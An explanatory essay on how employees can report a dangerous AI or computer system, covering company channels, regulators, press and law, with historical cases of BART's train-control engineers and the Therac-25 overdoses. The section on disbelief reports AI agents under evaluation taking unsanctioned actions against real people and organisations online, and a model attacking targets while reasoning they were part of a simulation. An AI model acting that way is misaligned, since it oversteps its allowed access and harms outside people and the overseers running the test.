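# Reporting a Dangerous AI or Computer System: Inside the Company or to the Authorities

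## What an employee can do about a system they think is dangerous

People who build, test or run AI and computer systems sometimes see them behave dangerously before anyone else does. Their options depend on who will listen, who can stop the system, and what the law and their contracts allow. For example, an engineer might see a model under test send data to a computer outside the test, or a control program release a brake that it should hold. If she repeats the test and the system behaves normally, her only evidence is one log file, which is not enough to prove her suspicion. Meanwhile, her colleagues expect to ship the product next month.

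An employee who passes on her suspicion becomes a whistleblower, which means a present or former member of an organisation who reports a danger or wrongdoing there to someone who may be able to act on it. The word covers a private conversation with a supervisor as well as testimony to a parliament. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes three audiences: the employer, a government body and the public. A report to a manager, a safety or legal team, a hotline or the board is internal. A report to a regulator, the police or a legislature is external, and a report to the press or directly to the public is a public disclosure. Retaliation is harm an employer does to someone for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or shares, harassment or a lawsuit.

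### Inside the company

An employee's manager is the nearest person to tell and usually the fastest to act. The manager can pause a test the same afternoon if their team owns the system, but otherwise can only pass the concern along. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary working conversations, because judging them takes a lot of context. It requires managers to escalate concerns "promptly" but sets no deadline. The risk to the employee at this stage is mostly retaliation that is slow and easy to deny. The policy counts isolating someone or singling them out as retaliation, but it exempts honest feedback and performance management, so a poor review six months later could be either retaliation or legitimate management.

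A safety or security team can read the log and try to reproduce the fault. How fast it can act depends on its authority. On 28 July 2026 the security team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, and the agents were acting against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. Its members could declare an incident themselves. A product engineer with the same evidence normally has to persuade someone with that authority, and risks a reputation for raising false alarms if the fault does not recur.

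A hotline suits an employee who distrusts her manager or wants to hide her name. OpenAI's hotline accepts anonymous reports and lets compliance staff ask the reporter questions. The company aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct, which covers breaches of law or company policy, within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. It sets neither deadline for AI safety concerns. Compliance staff review these with technical experts, in a process "not considered a formal investigation", and tell the reporter when they have finished. They try to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. An engineer who is right about a danger may therefore be told that the right people have already considered it. An intentional breach of the company's AI policies counts as misconduct, so if she can show one, her report gets a formal investigation and both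 deadlines.

California sets a higher standard for large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold). They must give staff who handle risk an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, as explained in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises AI insiders, welcomed OpenAI's new deadlines but found no promise of monthly updates in the policy. It also passed on a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act for the company, not for the person complaining. Anonymity also gives little protection when, for example, only three people could have seen the log that a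 report describes.

The board of directors can overrule the chief executive and halt a release, but it mostly hears what management reports. OpenAI's compliance staff may take a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found no way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to take the concern to the committee herself, and no deadline for the committee to respond. An engineer who writes to the directors anyway bypasses everyone who decides her pay.

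### Outside the company

A regulator can demand documents and impose fines. California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline, and the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the EU, takes reports through an online tool. Kodama and Chen note that California's law gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply to companies and don't require officials to act on an employee's tip.

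The engineer's risk in going to a regulator depends on her job, her country and the wording of the statute. The two most important legal phrases are "reasonable belief" and "substantial and specific danger". The reasonable belief test protects a reporter who turns out to be wrong, if she had good grounds. The substantial and specific danger standard protects warnings of serious, identifiable harm even where nobody has broken a law. Kodama and Chen advise seeing a lawyer before reporting, internally or externally, and many whistleblower lawyers offer a free consultation.

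The police can act within minutes when they have a person to find or a place to guard, but they have neither when a model has misbehaved once. The best-known case of AI staff debating whether to call the police concerned a dangerous user. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days, and OpenAI staff flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The company suspended the account but did not call the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In February 2026 the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

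Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. Accounts differ on who decided not to call the police. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the dozen staff made the decision themselves. Lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) allege that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. An employee who had called the police on her own would have disclosed a customer's private messages against her employer's decision, and could have expected to be held accountable for it.

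Legislators can summon executives, hold hearings and change the law, but they cannot switch a system off, and their work takes months or years. OpenAI names Congress among the authorities its staff may approach without telling the company first. An employee who testifies at a public hearing permanently gives up her anonymity.

A newspaper can publish an employee's concerns within days. It has no power over the system, but it can prompt people who do to act. In the twelve months to February 2026, AIWI counted sixteen cases in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who told Axios in November 2026 that the gap between the power of AI and human control of it was widening dangerously. Going to the press carries the greatest legal risk.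 Most staff have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids passing on confidential information, and OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

Resigning ends the engineer's part in the project and may draw attention to it. KSL's *Gambling with our lives* describes a number of AI employees who resigned publicly over safety. But she loses access to the logs just when she may need them, and her resignation doesn't oblige anyone who stays to act. She may also have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the company even by citing public facts. If keeping her vested equity (the shares or share rights she has already earned) depends on that agreement, she can lose more money by speaking out than she did by resigning.

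An employee who says nothing faces no immediate risk, but the fault remains for the next person who encounters it. If that person is hurt, the log will be evidence that the employee knew about the fault.

An employee can raise the concern with several people or bodies in turn. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside an AI company report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. This gives the developer a chance to fix the problem while keeping other routes open. Whistleblowers also tend to report internally before going outside, and most of the 30 well-known ones studied in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) faced retaliation.

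### Why warnings about machines are easily disbelieved

The engineer's first difficulty is that the fault did not come back. That is weak evidence that it was never there. AISI ran the challenge behind its July incident 122 times across several models, and agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the runs, or 8%. At that rate a single repeat shows nothing 92 times in 100, and a tester needs about 35 clean repeats before the chance of having missed the behaviour falls to 5%. For one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the rate was higher: nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even there, one repeat would look clean about four times in five. (These sums treat the runs as independent and the rate as constant, which is generous to the tester: a fault that depends on some unrecorded condition may never return in the laboratory.)

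Reproducing the behaviour does not settle what it means. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran the model in it. The model's written reasoning often treated the people it was attacking as part of the exercise, on invalid grounds. A sceptical manager could cite this to dismiss the episode as a model playing a game, but the paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

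The evidence is also technical and confidential. A line in a log means something only to people who know the system, most of whom work for the company. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that trade secrecy keeps many algorithms from outside scrutiny, and that courts have even refused defendants access to the source code of software that produced evidence against them. Outsiders also have little published material to check a warning against. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. An employee must therefore choose between a vague warning, which persuades few people, and a detailed one, which may breach their contract.

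Often nobody has broken a law. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol, which may be risky and against company policy but still legal. An official who enforces statutes may then have no grounds to act. Legislators have begun to close this gap. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point to bills in several states, including one in Colorado that would protect warnings of a substantial risk to public safety even if the developer has complied with every law. In California, large frontier developers now face fines for departing from their own published safety frameworks, so some breaches of company policy are also breaches of law. This rule does not cover dangers that a framework's writers did not foresee.

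Finally, the people inside the company who hear the warning have a stake in the product. A manager with a launch date or a board with investors can honestly prefer to believe that the log is a glitch. AIWI suggests that before reporting, insiders ask how likely it is that senior management does not already know about the problem, and whether the report fits the company's commercial aims. Outsiders with no stake may still doubt the warning, because alarming stories about a model also advertise its power. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that after AI agents acted outside their tests in the summer of 2026, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

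### How much a doubtful report is worth

Some of this disbelief is reasonable, since most alarms about rare hazards are false. But that is not a good reason for a company to ignore them, as a small calculation with illustrative figures shows.

Suppose that 2% of suspected hazards are real, and that an engineer who looks into one raises the alarm in 80% of the real cases and, mistakenly, in 10% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 suspected hazards, 200 are real and 9,800 are not. She reports 160 of the real ones and 980 of the false ones, so 14% of her 1,140 reports are right. Now suppose a second engineer, just as reliable, examines those 1,140 cases independently. She raises the alarm in 128 of the 160 real cases and 98 of the 980 false ones, so 57% of the 226 cases that both engineers report are real.

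| | Real hazards | False alarms | Chance that the hazard is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspected hazards | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| One report | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Two independent reports | 128 | 98 | 57% |

The probability rises from 14% to 57% only if the two alarms are independent. If a faulty sensor wrote a false entry in the log, it will mislead both engineers who read it, and the second alarm will add almost nothing to the first. If the second engineer repeats the first one's mistake in half of the false cases instead of a tenth, she confirms 490 false alarms along with the 128 real hazards, and the probability reaches only 21%. Ten people who sign a report based on the same log may provide little more evidence than one. A second test on different equipment, or a report from another site, is much stronger evidence.

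A report can be worth investigating even if it is probably false. Suppose an inquiry costs $100,000 and averts a $10 million loss if the hazard is real. Investigating then saves money on average whenever the probability of a real hazard is above 1%. A single report, at 14%, is well above that threshold. Investigating all 1,140 reported cases would cost $114 million and avert losses of $1.6 billion, although 980 of the inquiries would find nothing. On these figures, even an unexamined suspicion, at 2%, is worth investigating.

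A manager could fairly object that delaying the release costs more than the inquiry. If the delay adds $900,000, the total is $1 million and the break-even probability rises to 10%, so one report is still enough to justify the inquiry and the delay. If the total is $2 million, the break-even probability rises to 20%, and one report is no longer enough, though two independent reports are more than enough. If the inquiry would miss half of the real hazards, each of these thresholds doubles. An engineer and her manager can therefore agree that she is probably mistaken and still disagree about what to do, often because they differ on the size of the loss and the cost of delay.

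The calculation includes only the company's money. The engineer receives none of the $10 million, and with a 14% chance of being right, she will probably be wrong in front of the people who decide whether she keeps her job.

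## Three engineers and San Francisco's automatic trains, 1971–1975

Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee worked for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the public railway then under construction around San Francisco. By 1971 they doubted that the electronics meant to control its trains would work properly. Their managers did not act, so the engineers went in confidence to a board member. About four months later BART dismissed all three.

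Stephen Unger, an engineer who took their side, put the story together in 1973 from more than 40 letters, memos, reports and newspaper articles. He admits in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* that he could not interview the participants, though two of the three engineers wrote to him. He also wrote to several BART managers. Only one replied, and he would not explain the dismissals.

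### What the automatic control had to do

BART planned to run trains at up to 80 miles an hour over 75 miles of track, with an automatic system setting their speed. The system had to detect where each train was and keep the next one at least a safe braking distance behind. It divided the track into blocks 46 to 336 metres long and passed a low-voltage signal through the rails. When a train entered a block, its wheels and axles connected the two rails, and the equipment registered the block as occupied. The system then sent a lower speed command to any train coming up behind, and electronics on board that train carried it out.

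An attendant rode in the cab. The consultants who wrote the specification wanted to show him only the information he needed, because they worried that he might otherwise fall back on driving by hand. Gordon Friedlander covered BART for *Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Managers at Westinghouse Electric, which built the system, told him that they had disagreed with the consultants and had asked several times for the attendant to see more (Friedlander, 1975).

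The consultants were a consortium of three engineering firms, Parsons Brinckerhoff, Tudor and Bechtel, which BART had hired to design the railway and direct its construction. According to Roberts's *BART History*, an undated account attributed to a local newspaper reporter, Westinghouse won the control contract in 1967 with a bid of $26.1 million, $3 million below the next lowest. The law required BART to take the lowest bid. Westinghouse demonstrated parts of its design but never the complete system, and its managers told Friedlander that the schedule left no time to build a full station prototype on BART's property.

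### What the engineers saw

Hjortsvang had been a systems engineer at BART since 1966 and had spent ten months with the Westinghouse group that was developing the controls. His main complaint was that BART had no group of its own to check that the control and propulsion systems would work together. It relied on the consortium, which he thought was not set up for the task either. He raised his doubts with his superiors in conversation and in five memos, the first in April 1969. In one memo he predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average once the system was finished. That would mean four stopped trains in the 14-hour day that BART ran when it first opened. His managers made no significant response.

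Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with Hjortsvang from 1971, also wrote critical memos. He got vague spoken answers and warnings not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in the construction section, monitored the contractors who were installing and testing the control and communications equipment. He thought that BART and the consortium supervised this work unprofessionally, and that the opening dates they gave the public were plainly unrealistic. His managers did not respond to his concerns.

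Hjortsvang and Blankenzee worked side by side on the same system, while Bruder monitored different work in another section. BART's managers therefore had something close to two independent warnings, one about design and one about testing, but each went to a different part of the organisation.

### The approach to the board and the dismissals

In November 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, one of BART's twelve directors, and gave him written material that included a memo by Hjortsvang on the railway's system engineering. Hjortsvang later described this as a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention. According to Friedlander's *Case three engineers vs BART*, Hjortsvang felt at the time that the worst outcome for their proposals would be for Helix to "go public". Bruder was also cautious, and some months before the dismissals he politely refused to talk to a reporter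 who asked him about trouble at BART.

Helix consulted two other directors and gave a report on the problems to the whole board and top management. He then told the press about the dispute. On 24 or 25 February 1972 (accounts differ), the board held a public meeting at which Edward Burfine, a consulting engineer, presented the criticisms. Unger could not establish whether Helix, the three engineers or both had engaged Burfine. The consortium and Westinghouse, whose work he was criticising, answered him. The directors voted ten to two to support management, or eight to two according to one source.

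Helix had not named his informants, but BART's managers soon worked out who they were. The engineers falsely denied to management that they had prompted Helix to act. On 2 or 3 March BART gave them the choice of resigning or being fired. They refused to resign, and BART dismissed them without written reasons or an appeal. Hjortsvang said that B. R. Stokes, the general manager, accused them of disloyalty. (BART staff can now take such concerns to an inspector general, whose hotline lets them follow up a complaint with a case number and a PIN, as BART OIG's *Whistleblower* explains.)

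Bruder had also sought help outside BART, telephoning William Jones, the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers, the day before he expected the board to meet. Two members of the society's local Diablo chapter, Roy Anderson and Gilbert Verdugo, reviewed the evidence and corroborated the main points of the three engineers' allegations. BART's top managers declined to meet the society, which sent a report to the California State Senate on 19 June 1972. The legislature's analyst, Alan Post, used the report as the starting point for an investigation, but he did not publish his findings until November, after BART had opened its first line on 11 September.

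### The overrun at Fremont

On 2 October 1972, three weeks after the opening, a two-car train sped up when it should have slowed down for Fremont, the last station on the line. It ran past the platform and through a sand barrier, and one car came to rest on a dirt slope. A few passengers were hurt, none seriously.

Friedlander and Roberts trace the accident to a faulty crystal oscillator, a component in the car's speed control that produces a steady electrical frequency. Unger, in his encyclopedia entry *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, blames a short circuit in a transistor. The crystal is the more likely cause, because one of BART's first changes after the accident was to fit a backup crystal in every lead car.

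The component was only part of the failure. Woodrow Johnson, a Westinghouse vice president, told Friedlander that the car had gone into service without passing through its acceptance test. The evening before the accident, its attendant told a control tower that the car "was running too fast". The tower had no procedure for passing on such reports promptly, and the next morning BART coupled the car to a different train. Johnson had a motive for stressing these facts, because he was using them to argue that Westinghouse bore no responsibility. BART's managers maintained that the contract made Westinghouse responsible for making the system work.

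Unger calls the accident a decisive confirmation of the engineers' concerns. That is true of some of their concerns more than others. Hjortsvang's best-known prediction was about reliability: he expected failures that would stop trains. Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a safe state, which for a train usually means stationary. At Fremont the fault made the train go faster, which is a different and worse kind of failure, and none of the memos that Unger describes predicted it. (Frequent stoppages have a safety cost too. When BART's equipment wrongly showed a block as occupied, the attendant had to take the train through it under manual control.)

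The accident fits Bruder's warnings better. He had complained about poor supervision of testing and impossible opening dates, and the car that crashed had apparently missed its test because the railway was short of cars. By 1975 BART's managers agreed with him about the schedule. Lawrence Dahms, who had replaced Stokes as acting general manager, and William Rhine, the director of engineering, told Friedlander that BART had not allowed enough time to try out the system before opening or to train its operating staff. The accident also partly supports Hjortsvang's complaint that nobody was examining the system as a whole, since a single faulty component was enough to send a train through a barrier.

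### The case for management

BART's managers refused to discuss the dismissals, citing actual or possible legal action. *Divided Loyalties* (1980), a book on the affair by Robert Anderson, Robert Perrucci, Dan Schendel and Leon Trachtman, mainly presents management's point of view, according to Unger. Management had an arguable case, because the three had gone over their superiors' heads in secret, which many employers would call insubordination, and then lied about it. When a project's safety depends on honest reports, managers have good reason to object to engineers who deceive them.

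The lie is the strongest part of that case. The charge that they went around their superiors is weaker, because Hjortsvang had been writing memos for two and a half years before he approached Helix, who sat on BART's board. The secrecy is easy to understand. Blankenzee's managers had already warned him about making trouble, and BART fired all three engineers within days of the board's vote.

Management also defended itself by saying that it was already dealing with the problems. Stokes (1972) responded to Post's published report in *Statement by B. R. Stokes, General Manager*, issued 39 days after the Fremont accident. He called it "deplorable" that readers might infer that BART was unsafe, and insisted that nothing could be further from the truth. The chairman of the consortium's board of control supported him, telling the directors that the current problems were well known and that the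 consortium had hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, in 1969 to examine the system's safety and reliability. He also said that the consortium would not accept the control system until Westinghouse met the specification.

Some of this was true. Battelle had looked for hazards and found some. BART was also not yet relying on the automatic system alone, and a year after the opening its staff still had ultimate control of the trains in the traditional way. But the managers knew about hazards and opened the railway before removing them. Friedlander reported in *Bigger bugs in Bart?* (1973) that Battelle had identified potentially unsafe conditions that could arise if several train-detection circuits failed at once. He concluded that BART would have to modify and redesign the control system before it could run a full service safely.

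Several official inquiries reached similar conclusions. Post found instances of mismanagement and concluded that the system was not completely safe. A panel of three engineers, which the State Senate appointed in December 1972, judged the engineering of the train control to be below standard. One of them, Bernard Oliver, wrote to a Westinghouse vice president that the design "did not enjoy the attention of your top people". The panel's work led to a $1.3 million backup. After a train entered a block, the backup kept that block locked until the equipment detected the train in a block further on, even if it failed to detect the train in between. Westinghouse maintained that the backup was unnecessary. Oliver had an interest in the backup, since he was a vice president of Hewlett-Packard, which designed it.

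The California Public Utilities Commission, the state's transport regulator, opened its own safety investigation in February 1975. Its staff listed 67 safety-related items that needed correction, according to the commission's *Decision No. 87376* (1977). In September 1976, four years after the system opened, the commission ordered BART to deal with four items it considered urgent. By then BART had sued its consultants and suppliers for $237.8 million.

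These findings support the engineers' general view that BART was managing the control system badly, but they do not show that every memo was right or that the system was beyond repair. Unger himself later wrote that BART provided very good service after spending millions of dollars more.

### The lawsuit and the professional societies

The three engineers sued BART for $885,000, alleging breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. Blankenzee also alleged that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him by calling him a troublemaker.

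Unger's 1973 article in the newsletter of an IEEE committee on technology and society brought the case to the institute's attention. In March 1974 the committee asked IEEE's directors to intervene for the three engineers and to set up permanent support for engineers who put their careers at risk by acting ethically. The subject was awkward for the institute because its members included both employees and managers. Christiansen (1974) recalled in *Spectral lines* that when *Spectrum* decided to cover the lawsuit, colleagues warned its staff that they would make no friends on either side.

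IEEE's directors decided to file an *amicus curiae* brief, a submission from an organisation that is not a party to the case. IEEE took no position on the facts. It argued that engineers have an ethical obligation to protect public safety, that this obligation is an unwritten term of every engineer's employment contract, and that an employer who dismisses an engineer for honouring it therefore breaks the contract. The engineer would have to show a good-faith effort to meet the obligation. The claim about employment contracts was the easiest to challenge, because a profession can impose duties on its members without their employers' agreement.

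IEEE filed the brief on 9 January 1975, and shortly afterwards BART offered the engineers a settlement, reportedly of $75,000. That was about 8% of what they had claimed, or $25,000 each if they divided it equally. They accepted because they were short of money and unsure of winning, and their false denial to management had weakened their case. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the brief's argument and no precedent was set, but lawyers used its reasoning in later lawsuits. The engineers took between one and two years to rebuild their careers. Looking back, they felt that they could not have justified acting differently.

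The California society's support did not last. The immediate difficulty was its code of ethics. The national society's code required engineers to put the public welfare first and to notify the proper authority of dangers, but the California society also had a rule against criticising other engineers. In November 1972 several of its officers used that rule to charge the Diablo chapter with unethical conduct over its BART investigation. Jones, who had started the investigation, was among them. The society's board rejected the charges and commended the chapter, but by the end of the year the society had largely withdrawn from the affair. Unger attributes this to pressure from members who worked for the consortium's firms. Anderson (1974), in *Ethical professionals without support*, drew on the chapter's experience and concluded that engineering societies as then constituted probably could not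 protect members who acted to keep the public safe.

IEEE went further, though slowly. In 1978 it gave the three engineers its first award for outstanding service in the public interest, with $750 each. That year it also began letting members appeal to its Member Conduct Committee if an employer punished them for following its ethics code. ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics* counts three major cases before 2005, including BART, in which IEEE supported engineers in an ethical conflict. In each case the help came only after the engineers had lost their jobs, and the paper criticizes IEEE's board for since restricting even that support.

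## The Therac-25 radiation machine: reports the manufacturer did not believe

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state corporation, installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients. The hospital staff who reported trouble with the Therac-25 had already seen patients injured, unlike BART's engineers, who warned about a railway that had not yet hurt anyone. AECL still told most of these staff that the machine could not be responsible.

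Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They could not obtain records of how the manufacturer, AECL, developed the software, and had to infer much of the process from its correspondence. The people who reported the injuries were AECL's customers, so they were not whistleblowers in the sense used here. AECL had no power over their careers, and their main obstacle was its disbelief, not retaliation. The customers also had no access to the software or to other hospitals' complaints.

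### What the software had to keep safe

The machine accelerated electrons into a narrow, powerful beam. For shallow tumours, it aimed the beam at the patient and used magnets to spread it to a safe strength. For deeper ones, it fired the beam at a target that converted the electrons into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment.

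A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each of the two kinds of treatment. In a third position, it held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was that the machine would fire the stronger beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state. AECL left many of these safeguards off the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from code for an older machine and leaving little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant "2,700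 hours of use".

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. AECL excluded programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them, and apparently considered only hardware faults in the computer. It put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion without justifying the figure.

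In the clinics the machine often stopped, usually displaying the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64 that the operator's manual did not explain. If the software classed the stop as minor, the operator could resume by pressing the P key, up to five times in a row. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 such malfunctions on some days. Another operator testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

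### The first three injuries

On 3 June 1985 Katie Yarborough, a 61-year-old manicurist, had her twelfth radiation treatment after breast cancer surgery, at the Kennestone centre in Marietta, Georgia. The centre's machine had delivered 20,000 treatments successfully, according to Rose's *Fatal Dose* (1994). When the beam came on, Yarborough felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. About two weeks later the centre's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a red patch on her back that matched one on her chest, as if a burn had gone through her body. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a normal treatment dose.

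Still phoned AECL to ask whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later its engineers told him it could not. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that nobody had reported the accident to it before March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". But Yarborough, who lost her breast and the use of her arm, had sued AECL the previous autumn. The company apparently had no procedure for following up suspected accidents, so it gave only a technical answer to the physicist's question.

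On 26 July a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds, and its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P and got the same result, then tried three more times. The patient described an "electric tingling shock" in her hip. When she returned three days later with pain and swelling, the clinic took the machine out of service. An AECL technician later estimated her dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November. The autopsy found that if she had lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

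AECL accepted that something had gone wrong in Hamilton. It could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected one of the three small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. It changed the way the computer read the switches and told hospitals that the new arrangement was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, but it admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. When it wrote to four American users asking them to check the equipment by eye, it did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

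A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic wanted a stronger remedy, a device that would check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for the same device in November 1985 and told AECL to stop operators from restarting with a single key after a dose malfunction. AECL did not install the device. It kept the restart key but cut the number of permitted attempts from five to three.

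The third patient, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip in December 1985. The hospital's staff looked for another cause and even X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. They wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986. AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why neither the machine nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

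### Why the answers were convincing

AECL's answers were wrong, but doctors had some reason to accept them. Radiation often reddens the skin, and Yarborough's cancer specialist at first thought her redness was a normal reaction. The centre's director of radiation oncology said his staff had never seen an overdose of that size. Engineers who tested the machines found that they worked.

The claimed improvement in safety also influenced the staff at Yakima, whose physicist later wrote that, after a 100,000-fold improvement, they did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) observes that people seem to trust a calculated number more than experience. In every software accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used a risk calculation to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen.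 Engineers often reply that they cannot make decisions without such calculations. Leveson points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and had not lost a submarine in 54 years. That record does not show how much of the programme's success came from excluding probabilities.

On the first section's illustrative figures, three independent reports would raise the probability of a real hazard from 2% to 91%. Someone who started from AECL's figure of four in a billion would reach only about two in a million after the same three reports. AECL's figure was so low that almost no hospital report could have overcome it, and it left out the programming errors that the hospitals were encountering.

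The hospitals could not combine their reports either, because they did not know about one another's patients. By February 1986 AECL knew about the Hamilton accident and should have known about Yarborough's lawsuit, but it told the Yakima hospital there were apparently no similar cases. When users later complained about the lack of information, AECL's representative said the company did not want to spread rumours.

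### How Tyler reproduced the fault

By 21 March 1986, the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25. That day, a man came for his ninth treatment after having a tumour removed from his back. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons. The operator was experienced and typed quickly. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor up to correct it, and pressed the return key to accept the remaining entries, which were right. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

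The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side described this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work. The display showed 6 units of radiation out of the 202 requested, so the operator pressed P to continue.

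The patient had felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to fetch help when the second burst hit his arm. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator learned that something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. A doctor suspected an electric shock, and the centre used the machine for the rest of the day. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on an area about a centimetre across. He lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died five months after the accident.

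The centre shut the machine down the next day. Two AECL engineers tested it for a day without producing Malfunction 54, and one of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the centre's physicist, says he asked about other overdoses and AECL's staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him they knew of none. Leveson and Turner find this odd, given the reports AECL had already received from Hamilton and Yakima. The engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm checked and found none. Hager confirmed that the machine was satisfactorily calibrated, and the centre began using it again on 7 April.

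Four days later the same operator treated a man with skin cancer on his face. She made the same correction, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning for help. He told her he felt "fire" on the side of his face. He died on 1 May of radiation injury to his brain.

Hager took the machine out of service at once and told AECL, but he didn't wait for its engineers to investigate. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and the two of them repeated it until, after much effort, they reproduced Malfunction 54. They found that the overdose depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce the fault at will. His first measurement of the dose was 804 rads, but he realised that the dose was too high for his instrument to measure accurately. After adjusting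 his method, he put it at more than 4,000 rads.

The next day an AECL engineer called to say he could not reproduce the error. Hager explained that the engineer had to type faster. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine. Two days after the accident, it reported a dose of 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of simultaneous tasks. When the operator reached the bottom of the screen, one part of the program treated the prescription as complete and began setting up the beam, which included about eight seconds of adjusting magnets. The program should have checked for corrections throughout, but a coding mistake made it stop checking after the first short delay. If the operator changed X-rays to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, this part of the program missed the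 change. Another part, which moved the turntable, used the corrected entry. The machine then fired a beam set for X-rays with the turntable in position for electrons. The beam was too strong for the machine's dose monitors, which is why they gave such a low reading.

An engineer who typed slowly could have repeated the treatment all day without finding this fault. AECL's failure to reproduce it was therefore weak evidence against the operator's report, because the tests did not match her typing speed. She was the best person to tell AECL how fast she typed, although she did not at first know that her speed mattered.

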